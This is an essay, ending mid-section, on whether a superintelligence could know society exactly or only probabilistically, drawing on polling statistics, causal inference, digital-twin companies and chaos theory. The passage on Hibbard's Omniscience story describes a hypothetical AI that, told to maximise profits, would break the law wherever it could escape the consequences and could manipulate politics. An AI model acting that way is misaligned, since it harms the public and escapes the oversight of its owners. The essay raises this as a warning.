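# Whether a superintelligent machine would know society in detail where social scientists can only estimate it statistically

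## What the claim says, and what social statistics can and cannot do

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) wrote in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, that a super-intelligent machine would have "precise answers to social questions that humans struggle to approximate via statistics". Writers on AI now call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None exists, and in 2001 Hibbard thought that intelligent machines might take about a hundred years to arrive.

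Hibbard came to the subject from software for scientific visualisation. According to On Wisconsin, the alumni magazine of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he worked on projects at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center from 1978 until he retired in 2004. He published a book with the same title as the column in 2002, and since retiring he has written and spoken about the ethics of AI.

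In the 2001 column, Hibbard imagines a machine in conversation with billions of people at once. It would be a nearly infallible investor (until the stock market disappeared, partly for that reason), and it would solve social problems far better than "any army of social workers". He restated the idea in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), writing that such a mind would know the political and economic behaviour of almost everyone in detail, "rather than relying on population statistics". It is not entirely clear how literally to take "precise", since elsewhere in the 2001 column he writes that machines can learn to predict the future "approximately", as investors' software already did with security prices.

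"Social questions" is also a wide phrase. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort the scientific uses of data into three tasks, and the same sorting works for questions about society:

- Descriptive: how many people hold this opinion today?
- Predictive: will this woman vote next month, or will this government fall within the year?
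- Causal: what would happen to turnout if the state made voting compulsory?

Hibbard's investor needs answers to predictive questions, and his social worker to causal ones. The statisticians Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, argue that these tasks are mathematically distinct, with different targets and different tests of success, so doing well at one does not show that anyone can do well at another. A reader could therefore accept Hibbard's claim for descriptive questions and reject it for predictive and causal ones.

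### What people think now

Pollsters answer descriptive questions by asking a sample. Sampling error is the error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and half of them favour a policy. By chance the sample may hold a few too many supporters or a few too few, but the share in the whole country probably lies within about 3 percentage points of half. This band is the margin of error, which Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe as the range in which the true answer likely falls. By the usual convention it is the band that would catch the true figure in 95 of 100 such polls:

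1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The formula does not include the size of the country, which hardly matters as long as the country is much larger than the sample. A sample of 1,000 people can therefore stand in for a census, which, as PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* points out, nobody can hold every time someone wants to know what people think. The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and halving it requires four times as many interviews. The newspaper Dawn puts the margin at about four points for 600 voters and just over three for 1,000.

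A poll's published margin of error understates the total error because it covers only random sampling, according to Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024). The classic example of other error is the American presidential election of 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed its survey to telephone owners, car owners and country club members, who were richer than the electorate as a whole, and predicted the wrong winner. Dawn notes that a margin of error would have been meaningless there because the sample missed whole parts of the population. Pollsters now correct some of this error by weighting, which Pew describes as a statistical adjustment that brings the sample into line with the population on key characteristics.

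A bigger sample removes only part of a poll's error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error than commonly reported?* cites a 2016 study from the American Statistical Association that examined 4,221 late-campaign polls and found a real margin of error of 6 to 7 points, compared with the 3 points that pollsters usually report. If sampling error and the other errors are independent, their squares add, so a pollster who kept the same methods but interviewed an enormous number of people would reduce the margin from 6 or 7 points to about 5 or 6.

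Nonresponse also limits what a poll can show. Suppose a pollster approaches 1,000 people, 600 answer, and 300 of those favour a policy. The 400 who did not answer might all oppose it or all support it, so support among the thousand could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. To narrow that range, the pollster has to assume something about the people who did not answer, for instance that they think like respondents of the same age and education. Sosa and Betancourt point out that no method of filling in missing answers turns them into observed ones.

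A machine that knew everyone's present opinion could count exactly how many people think something today. There would be no sampling error, because nobody would be missing from the count, and the result would not depend on the wording of a question or on people's honesty in answering it. But the count would cover only today's opinions. Some of the 6 or 7 points in the election polls probably arose after the interview, when people changed their minds or stayed at home, and a perfect record of opinion on the day of the poll would not have shown that.

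### What people will do

For predictive questions, analysts look for patterns that link what they can observe now to what happens later, and then check the predictions against cases that the model has not seen. The usual measure of success for quantities such as income or school grades is explained variance, written R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to person i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person, and ȳ is the average over everyone. The numerator adds up the model's squared errors. The denominator adds up the squared errors from guessing the average for each person. R² is thus the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for. A value of 1 means every prediction was right, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

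A model may fall short of 1 because it is a poor model, in which case a cleverer analyst could build a better one from the same data. But there is also a limit to how far any model can reduce error with the information it has. Sosa and Betancourt define the best predictive rule as the one with the smallest expected error, given the information that goes in. Whatever error that rule still makes is called irreducible error. It is irreducible only for a given set of information, so new information can lower it, but more intelligence applied to the old information cannot. How far it would fall if a machine had everything there is to know about a person is an open question.

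A worked example shows how exact knowledge of a total can go with ignorance of persons. Suppose that each of a million people has a 60% chance of voting, that they decide independently of one another, and that an analyst knows all this. The expected number of votes is 600,000. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance between the result and that expectation, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 490

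So the analyst can predict a turnout of 60% and will almost certainly be right to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But for any one of the million people, the analyst's best guess is "she will vote", which is wrong four times in ten, or about 400,000 times if made for everyone. The R² of these individual predictions is 0, because everyone has the same chance of voting and the best prediction for each person is the average.

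Suppose the analyst then learns that half of the million people are keen, each with a 90% chance of voting, and the other half are reluctant, each with a 30% chance. The expected total is still 600,000, and its standard deviation falls only from 490 to about 390. Predictions about individuals improve much more. R² rises from 0 to about 0.38, and an analyst who guesses that the keen will vote and the reluctant will not is right eight times in ten, which still leaves 200,000 wrong guesses. The analyst knows each person's correct probability of voting but not whether that person will vote. To give Hibbard's "precise answers" about individuals, a machine would need information that identifies the 50,000 keen people who will stay at home and the 150,000 reluctant ones who will vote, so that nearly everyone's probability moves to either 0% or 100%.

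The accuracy of the total depends on people deciding independently, so that their individual errors mostly cancel out. If a storm on polling day could lower everyone's chance to 55%, and fair weather could raise it to 65%, the total would differ from 600,000 by about 50,000 in either case, which is a hundred times the standard deviation for independent decisions.

Social scientists have a shorter record of prediction than the phrase "struggle to approximate" might suggest, partly because they long had other aims. Hofman, Sharma and Watts wrote in *Science* that researchers had historically sought causal explanations of social phenomena while often ignoring how well those explanations predicted outcomes. The low accuracy of older work is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a determined effort at prediction could be. Hofman and his colleagues also asked for a better account of the theoretical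 limits to prediction in complex social systems.

### What would happen if something changed

Causal questions compare the world as it is with a world in which someone acted differently. For a single person, that means comparing the outcome with an intervention to the outcome without it, and nobody ever sees both. Researchers therefore settle for a treatment effect, which is the average difference that the intervention makes, as measured in an experiment. Sosa and Betancourt write this as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, and E is the average over the population.

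Predictive skill does not supply this number. Hernán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that finds earlier hospital stays to be a good predictor of death among heart patients, which does not mean hospitals should stop admitting them. In a subtler case, among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. An algorithm that adjusts for birthweight because it predicts death well can therefore make smoking look protective. This adjustment is a mistake because smoking itself affects birthweight, which the analyst has to know from a source other than the data. Hernán and colleagues conclude that metrics computed from the data cannot show how accurate a causal estimate is, even if the whole population has been measured perfectly, so this limit would also apply to a machine with complete records of everyone.

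Researchers can get around this by assigning the treatment at random. Suppose election officials send a reminder letter to a random half of the million voters, and 63% of that half vote, compared with 60% of the rest. Because the split was random, the two halves were otherwise alike, so the letter raised turnout by 3 points, give or take 0.2. The officials can know this without a theory of why people vote.

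They still do not know whom the letter affected. It may have brought out 3% of the people and left everyone else as they were, or it may have brought out 13% and annoyed another 10% into staying at home. Both possibilities produce the same figures, 60 and 63, however many voters take part. Sosa and Betancourt prove that when two states of the world generate identical data but differ in the answer, no method can be relied on to find the right answer in both. As data accumulate, a reliable method would have to land near the first answer almost always in one state and near the second almost always in the other. But the data look the same in both states, so the method would have to land near two different answers almost always, which is impossible however clever the method or powerful the computer.

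Sosa and Betancourt say that this result sets no boundary between human and machine intelligence, and they list the ways around it: a new design, outside evidence, stronger assumptions or a different question. A machine that knew each voter well enough to tell who resents official letters would have outside evidence. Hernán and colleagues also allow an exception to their argument. In the board game Go, the rules are known and complete, so a program that predicts well can also work out what would follow from a move that nobody made. They object to treating medicine or society the same way because people know the governing laws only in part, those laws are not deterministic, and trial and error is often impossible. A superintelligence might learn more of the laws, but if the laws governing people are not deterministic, that limit would remain.

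### Where the views part

Hibbard holds that a machine that knew almost everyone individually could replace statistical estimates with exact answers. A rival view is that the machine would still deal in probabilities, but better ones than any human forecaster has. Others hold that no one can have some of this knowledge in advance, because it concerns choices, discoveries and reactions that have not happened yet.

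All three can agree about a count of present opinions. They disagree about these points, on which evidence of some kind exists:

- how much of a person's future remains unpredictable when the records are very full;
- whether an AI model of a particular person captures that person or only people of the same sort;
- whether AI can say what a social intervention will do before anyone has tried it;
- whether knowledge of individuals adds up to knowledge of what they do together;
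- whether forecasts of political and social events keep improving as AI becomes more capable;
- whether a prediction stays true once people hear of it or somebody acts on it.

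## The case that a machine would know society person by person

Hibbard's case for precise answers starts from the number of people a mind can know well. In the 2001 column, he wrote that many biologists believe larger brains helped early African hominids by letting each one keep up relationships with 150 to 200 others, and so work in larger groups. He expected machines with far larger brains to keep up relationships with far more people.

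In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) used the number of people a mind can know well as a practical way to think about a machine's power. Humans can know about 200 people well, and he saw no limit for machines if they go on designing ever more intelligent successors. The same essay also gives reasons why minds are hard to predict. In 2008 Hibbard objected to using IQ instead, because it is difficult to understand what an IQ of a million would mean. He did not think any single number could measure intelligence, and this one leaves out abilities such as mathematics, but it seemed to him relevant to power in the human world.

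To know everyone, a machine would have to keep track of about 800 billion relationships, assuming each of 8 billion people knows 200 others (8 billion × 200 ÷ 2, because each relationship joins two people).

### How servers would come to know everyone

Hibbard thought in 2008 that the work had already begun at Google, whose servers kept the search histories of hundreds of millions of users. Once such servers could hold a conversation, he wrote, the histories would grow into detailed simulation models of their users' minds. A simulation model, in his sense, is a learner's inner copy of the world, which it improves by making predictions and correcting the ones that turn out wrong. A server that talked with a woman every day could keep predicting what she would say or do next and use its wrong predictions to improve its model of her. This would be a person-level model, meaning a model of one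 individual rather than a group or an average person.

He also expected one or a few servers to end up with nearly everybody because of Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of people connected to it. A network with 60% of all users would then be worth more than twice as much as a rival with 40% (0.6² ÷ 0.4² = 2.25), so users have a reason to move to the larger one, which widens the gap.

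Hibbard asserts without argument that the rule will apply to intelligent servers, but there is a reason it might. A server that knows a random half of the population knows both people in only a quarter of all friendships, while a server that knows everyone knows both people in all of them. Doubling the number of people a server knows therefore quadruples the number of friendships in which it knows both people.

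This process would end with the machine described in the 2001 column, which would know everyone intimately and could grasp, in a single thought, the thoughts of huge numbers of people and the interactions among them. People today are supposedly linked by chains of six acquaintances, but Hibbard wrote that with such a machine in the middle, there would be one degree of separation for all of humanity. In 2008 he wrote that this detailed knowledge of people would give the machine enormous power to predict and influence politics and the economy.

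### The company called Omniscience

Hibbard (2014) gives the fullest picture of such a machine in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book about how to design AI that does not harm people. He imagines that everyone has an electronic companion, built into a phone-like device, clothes or jewellery. People use it to get the news, order food, phone their friends and direct their cars, and they also play chess against it or just chat with it. A large corporation named Omniscience supplies all the companions and connects them to one central AI.

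The AI combines what it knows about each customer into a detailed model of human society, which includes maps of friendships and business relations and how particular people influence one another. Suppose a man buys whatever his sister recommends and ignores his colleagues, and his sister has just told her companion how much she likes her new bicycle. The AI can guess that the man will want a bicycle too, and then predict the effect on everyone who listens to him. In this way it could predict which ideas and products will spread by word of mouth and find the best way to promote them. It could do the same for public policies that favour Omniscience.

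The company's own chief executive cannot understand the model. Hibbard compares the AI with Google's self-driving car of the time, which might measure its distance from a stop sign as 9.31 metres. A passenger's picture of the street was less exact but good enough to take over the driving, and the passenger also knew about the office at the end of the journey, which the car's model left out. With Omniscience, however, the AI's model holds far more than a human mind can. Hibbard likens understanding it to taking the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head. The engineers cannot explain the model to the chief executive either, because the AI learned it from data and nobody designed it.

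So the chief executive gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits. Hibbard tells the story mainly to warn against that instruction, because an AI that followed it would break the law wherever it could escape the consequences. The story also suggests a limit to how useful the machine's "precise answers" would be to a social scientist, who could later check whether a prediction came true but could not follow the reasoning behind it.

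The story is weak evidence because Hibbard assumes that the AI can predict what will spread, and does not show that anyone could do so from the conversations of billions of customers.

### What the argument needs

Hibbard's conclusion follows only if four things are true:

- Access to data: the machine can get enough information about nearly everyone.
- Capacity to model each person: the information is enough to predict this particular woman, and not merely women of her age and education.
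- Adding up: models of individuals combine into a correct picture of markets, elections and social movements.
- Stability: the knowledge stays true when the machine, or whoever owns it, makes use of it.

If one of these is only partly true, the machine would get better estimates instead of exact answers, as the first rival view predicts. A machine with complete access to data could still fail on any of the other three.

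### What data a machine could get

Hibbard listed the main sources of information about individuals in his 2014 book. People reveal their deepest thoughts in their searches, and courts have convicted murderers partly on their searches for ways to kill. Credit card companies know their customers' habits well enough to detect a thief from unusual purchases. Phone companies can track anyone carrying a switched-on phone. Hibbard expected companions much like those of Omniscience within about 15 years, and thought they would be so useful that only a small percentage of people would decline them.

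That forecast has held up fairly well. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one in seven people on Earth. Many of them, though, use it for occasional questions, not as a companion that runs their day.

Storing facts about a user is also easier than modelling one. Joon Sung Park is the chief executive of Simile, a company that builds AI simulations of people. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Simulation*, he says that ChatGPT and Claude already know a lot about their users and tailor their answers accordingly, but that he has not yet seen a personal assistant that lives up to the ambition. OpenClaw, a personal agent, stores information about its user in a text file. This works because language models read text well, but finding the right facts is hard once the file is very large. Park thinks that some knowledge of people has to go into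 the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Park's research gives some idea of what conversation can reveal. While at Stanford, he and his colleagues spent two hours with each of about 1,000 Americans, much of it on an interview about their life stories. They used the data to make digital twins, each made by giving a language model data about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. By Park's account, the twins predicted people's later answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own earlier answers. However, Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were based on.

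An assistant that talks with someone for years has far more than two hours with them, but the user may talk only about things like spreadsheets and recipes and never mention their childhood. A company could have the assistant ask about it. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park says that Simile is training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person in as little time as possible.

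### What it would miss

People leave a great deal out of what they type. Park says that the web text used to train language models consists mostly of what people say rather than what they do. He gives the example of his 40-minute walk home at Stanford, which he liked because it helped him think. A model asked how he should get home would probably have called a car or looked up the bus. One of the podcast's hosts points out that he doesn't keep records of his own health or habits, so he has none to hand over.

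Hibbard would answer that the machine need not rely on typing. In 2001 he expected computers in every significant human-made object, and in 2014 he expected the police to install many more cameras with face recognition and the public to approve, out of fear of crime and terrorism. A machine with access to all of these would have seen Park walking home. Thoughts that a person neither voices nor acts on are harder to reach, but *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that one start-up, Constellation Systems, wants to link neural signals, physiology and behaviour in one model.

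Even a complete record would leave out what people would have done in other circumstances, which makes causal questions difficult. This is why Park considers experiments the most important kind of data, so Simile runs its own with real stakes, for instance in an online shop that delivers what participants choose to buy.

The data that do exist are split among firms. One firm has a man's searches, another his purchases and a third his movements, and he may behave differently in each place. Park says that people are guarded on LinkedIn and adopt a persona on Twitter, while Facebook comes closer to their ordinary selves. A company with only the LinkedIn data would know the man mostly as a professional.

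The split matters even more for relationships. If OpenAI's weekly users were a random seventh of humanity, both people would be users in only about 2% of friendships (1/7 × 1/7). The real share must be higher, because friends tend to live in the same countries and pick up the same habits. Users also talk about friends who are not users, which reveals some other friendships. But OpenAI's data would still fall far short of the map that Omniscience has.

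In the 2014 book, Hibbard thought it likely that there would be several superintelligent systems with different owners, each perhaps with a more detailed model of the part of the world its owner controls. He added that they might decide to share their models, much as people and countries cooperate. Firms already do something similar on a small scale. Park says that Simile's clients want to use their own customer records to improve its simulations, and he mentions the American pharmacy chain CVS, which has perhaps 90 million customers.

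Privacy law restricts some of this sharing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm to have a legal ground for using personal data, generally forbids it to reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. As long as governments enforce them, such rules make it less likely that any one machine will have the data it would need to know everyone. They leave open whether a machine that had the data could do so.

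People could also refuse to take part. Hibbard proposed two levels of opting out of the AI he designed in his book. At the stricter level, the AI would observe a person only incidentally, for instance when she spoke with someone it was watching. This would protect her less than it seems, because if she knows 200 people who all have companions, the AI will hear about her from all 200.

The premise about data therefore does not look like the weakest of the four. Companies now collect much of what Hibbard expected them to collect, and the largest barriers are commercial and legal, which could change. Mergers and new laws could not, however, provide data on the thoughts people keep to themselves or on what they would have done in situations that never arose.

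### Companies that make a similar claim

Several companies now promise something close to Hibbard's machine. Simile's *The Simulation Company* makes the boldest claim, that the company is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Park founded Simile with his Stanford advisers, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, after Smallville, a project in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. Simile had raised $100 million when it made the claim. A later round raised more than $200 million and valued the company at $2 billion, according to *The Human Layer of AI*, an announcement by its investor Bain Capital Ventures.

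Park wants to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth within five or ten years. Simile now works with tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that Simile made 400,000 digital twins for CVS, about one for every 20,000 people alive. The same article describes a research project, MatrAIx, that has built 8.3 billion AI personas, about as many as there are people on Earth.

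A simulation can have as many personas as a society has people without modelling the real individuals. A host of the *Latent Space* podcast described an earlier set of a billion personas, from the Chinese company Tencent, as a combination of all the professions and backgrounds in the world. Park replied that this method retrieves statistics already in the language model. If those statistics were correct and detailed enough, he said, simulation would be a solved problem, but in his experience they are not. Such personas are a very detailed form of the population statistics that Hibbard's machine was supposed to replace.

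Simile has competitors. Renbarger reports that Prior Computers, founded by researchers and engineers from MIT and Harvard, aims to predict what people will do in any setting, and that Aaru sells simulated customers to replace market research. Huxiu reports that Aaru incorrectly predicted the 2024 American election.

University researchers have made broad claims too. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* presents Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and quotes one of the model's makers as saying that it can predict behaviour in any situation described in natural language. The scientific paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which uses data from 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants, limits the claim to experiments that can be expressed in natural language.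 That claim is much narrower, because choosing between two options in a laboratory is a small part of life.

The University of Michigan School of Information says that Be.FM, another behavioural model, is not yet designed to predict elections or peace deals. *SimBench*, a test that combines 20 datasets on subjects from moral decisions to economic choices, found that the best language models simulate people with "meaningful but modest" fidelity.

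Park also disagrees with Hibbard's assumption that a more intelligent machine will know people better. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Park says that larger models have kept improving at problems with objective answers, while their ability to simulate people has more or less levelled off. He attributes this to their training, which aims at rational answers, whereas people are often irrational. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Simile sells an alternative. A rational machine could also predict a mistake without making it, as a chess teacher does when she sees which trap a pupil will fall into. Park's observation counts against the idea that knowledge of people comes automatically with intelligence, but it does not show that a superintelligence that set out to learn about people would fail.

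### Situations that nobody has seen

In *Predicting human behaviour*, the psychologist Tom Stafford criticizes Simile's phrase "any situation". Drawing on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, he describes prediction in terms of a situation X and an outcome Y. A model with data on what people did in situations X₁, X₂ and X₃ can easily reproduce those outcomes, and it can estimate the outcome of a situation between X₁ and X₂. Neither ability shows that it can predict what people will do in X₄, a situation outside the range of its data. Yet people most want predictions for situations like X₄, such as a new product or a new kind of crisis.

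Physics can predict new situations because it has found the principles that produce the data. The same mechanics applies to a ball kicked in New York and a rocket launched in Kenya. Language models, on Stafford's account, capture patterns in what people have done and written without the causes behind them, so they have nothing to apply to a new situation. People also differ from one another and change with experience, so old data are a poor guide to what they will do. And nobody can check a model against a truly new case beforehand, because the data do not exist yet.

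A reader commented on the essay that existing models already predict crowds and crime reasonably well, and that Stafford had not explained why language models could not refine them. A more direct answer is that Centaur reportedly also predicts choices in tasks that were not in its training data. This is some evidence for the case, but a new task in a psychology laboratory is probably much more like the old ones than a new technology or a war is like anything in the data.

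The point about checking is also too strong. Researchers can write down a model's predictions before a new product goes on sale or a new law takes effect, then compare them with what happens. A long run of successes in new situations would be good evidence that the model can handle others, though weaker evidence for kinds of situation that never came up during the run.

Stafford's objection is strongest against companies that rely on patterns in text. It is weaker against Hibbard's machine, whose simulation model traces cause and effect, and Stafford accepts that a causal account of why people act as they do could apply to new situations. The remaining disagreement is over whether human behaviour has general principles that a superintelligence could find, like those that govern the motion of balls and rockets, or whether its causes vary so much between people and over time that the machine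 would have to learn many of them afresh.

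## The case that it would still deal in probabilities

Finding the principles behind human behaviour would not guarantee exact predictions. Meteorologists know the physics of air and water well, but they cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next month. People who think a superintelligence would still deal in probabilities expect it to have the same trouble with society.

A mind that knows the present only approximately cannot predict a chaotic system for long, even if the laws of nature fix the future exactly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this point from chaos theory to answer the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of every object at one instant. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". The essay, written for AI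 Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, leaves open whether the laws of nature do fix the future. It defines a superintelligence as a machine with as much memory and computing power as the laws of physics allow, so any limit it finds also applies to weaker machines.

### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially as the forecast reaches further ahead. If the initial error is ε₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after a time t is

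ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(λt)

Suppose the forecaster can tolerate an error of size a. The forecast is useful until ε(t) reaches a, and solving for t gives the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecaster can see:

T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(a ÷ ε₀)

Because the initial error sits inside a logarithm, huge improvements in measurement extend the horizon only a little. For example, let errors double every two days, so that λ = ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35 per day, and let the forecaster tolerate 32 times the initial error. That allows five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times more exact would add

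ln(1,000) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 20 days

The horizon is now 30 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 50. Forecasting a year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵³ times more exact than the original ones. Heninger and Johnson call this pattern "logarithmic returns".

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, tries this out on a very simple equation, in which an object's position each second is the square of its previous position minus 1.9:

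xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9

The object starts at 0.5 metres. An observer who measures that starting point with an error of one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres) can predict the object's position for 49 seconds before the prediction is off by more than half. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to 74 seconds. Even with an error of only the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, the observer could predict the position for only about three times as long as with an error of one ångström.

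Real weather may be even harder to predict. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the ultimate limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, regardless of the amount of data. The formula above has no such limit, since each thousandfold improvement adds the same 20 days. A limit can arise if very small errors grow faster than larger ones, because each improvement then adds less time than the one before.

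No forecaster can start with zero error. Instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and models leave out some outside forces. A superintelligence could reduce these errors, but the random motion of atoms is another source of error, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

### What stays predictable

Heninger and Johnson concede that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict what it will do at a given moment. For example, if 1.9 is changed to 2 in the equation above, errors double every second on average, and the object's position soon becomes unpredictable. Mathematicians can still work out how often it visits each place. From almost any starting point, it spends exactly a third of its time between 1 and 2 metres. They can give only a probability for where it will be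 in an hour, but that probability is exact.

If society worked like that, a superintelligence could correctly predict that 4% of a city's restaurants will close next year without being able to name them all. This would give Hibbard part of what he wanted, because a government planning unemployment benefits needs the total more than the names.

Some chaotic systems do not allow even this. Heninger and Johnson describe non-stationary chaos, in which the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, and multistable chaos, in which the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. A country would be multistable if one small quarrel could determine whether it had a long peace or a long civil war, each with its own typical prices, crime and migration. Statistics from the peace would then be a poor guide to the war. Heninger and Johnson think that some patterns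 survive even here and that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed. But it could not recover the information that the chaos had made unpredictable.

### Hibbard's own caveat

Hibbard himself made the comparison with the weather in his 2005 essay. He wrote that instability limits the prediction of complex systems however powerful the computers are, and that minds are "particularly non-linear and unpredictable" because they make predictions themselves. (In a non-linear system, effects are not proportional to their causes.) He added that this unpredictability would increase with intelligence.

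He does not explain the link, which may be that minds react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Two drivers may each take the side road because each expects the other to take the main road, and a slight change in what one expects would send that driver onto the main road.

Soon afterwards in the same essay, Hibbard writes that a machine that knows everyone well would have great power to predict and manipulate economics and politics. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, which he offered as a reason to be sceptical of any account, including his own, of the world after machines begin to design more intelligent machines. He may therefore have been thinking mainly of the machines. People would stay as intelligent as they are now, and a machine that kept improving might find them increasingly easy to predict. But the earlier statement is about minds in general,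 and the society he describes would also contain machines far more intelligent than people. By his own argument, the behaviour of those machines would be the hardest to predict.

The statements are consistent if "great power to predict" means much better odds, but they conflict with a literal reading of the "precise answers" he had promised in 2001. He used "approximately" in the same column, which suggests that the weaker reading is closer to what he believed. If so, he and the holders of the second view disagree mainly about how good the odds would become.

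### How much room there is above human forecasters

A limit on prediction matters less if people are still far from it. AI Impacts therefore asks how close humans already are to that limit, and people who accept that it exists give quite different answers.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes chaotic systems among several limits on what intelligence can achieve. He writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict "only marginally further ahead" in such a system than today's humans and computers. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* describes one such case, in which improving the measurement from one ångström to 10⁻³⁵ metres extended how far ahead the system could be predicted from about half an hour to just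 under three hours.

Amodei also lists a lack of data as a limit. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without more data. But he finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and he thinks a large group of very clever people could speed up progress on many scientific and even social problems. Given time, they could build instruments to collect the missing data. He does not say that society as a whole is chaotic, so we cannot infer from his remark about the three-body problem how far ahead an AI could predict an election.

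*Limits of the Technological Singularity* is more pessimistic and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. Besides chaos, it cites an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish searched for the best move in 100 half-finished games. Stockfish was no more likely to find the best move after searching about a billion positions than after searching about 8 million. However, the experiment counted as "best" the three moves that Stockfish itself ranked highest after a still longer search. The experiment therefore shows the limits of one method of playing chess, and the paper also reports that AlphaZero, which uses a different method based on neural networks, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games.

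The same paper points out how valuable a small advantage can be. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. An investor with slightly better odds than everyone else could become very rich without knowing for certain what any share will do.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting.

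This is hard to explain if everyone was already near a logarithmic limit. Suppose errors in political forecasts double every 20 days. Forecasting 200 days further ahead would then take about a thousand times better information, which the superforecasters surely did not have. More likely, the other participants used their information poorly. A machine that used the same information better than the superforecasters did might forecast considerably further ahead before the logarithmic limit began to matter.

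Sotala describes some ways a machine could predict events better than people. People can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models handle thousands of variables. In an example he takes from the psychologist Gary Klein, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor didn't foresee that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had said. A larger model could include this caution and be corrected again after its next mistake.

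Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they find out about them. Sotala notes that weather forecasters become experts because they do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new kind of case each time and may never find out. A machine that talked with everyone daily would have the weather forecaster's advantages when predicting what people will buy or whom they will phone, but its position would be nearer to the analyst's when predicting wars and revolutions. Sotala adds that forecasts of geopolitical events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and get close to chance at three to five years.

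The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the irreducible error in both areas is high and trained people are already close to the limit, so a more intelligent forecaster or persuader could gain little. A critic replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that events had falsified these predictions or soon would.

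Researchers can test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim by comparing AI with trained people. An AI that made half as many errors as the best human teams would prove them wrong, but it would still be dealing in probabilities, so the second view does not depend on the result.

### Whether people and societies are chaotic

The argument from chaos applies to society only if society or the people in it are chaotic. The evidence about people is mixed, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, and so can the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it is chaotic.

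Recordings from whole brains are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when prediction errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more exact would extend predictions by three to five seconds. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or only noise.

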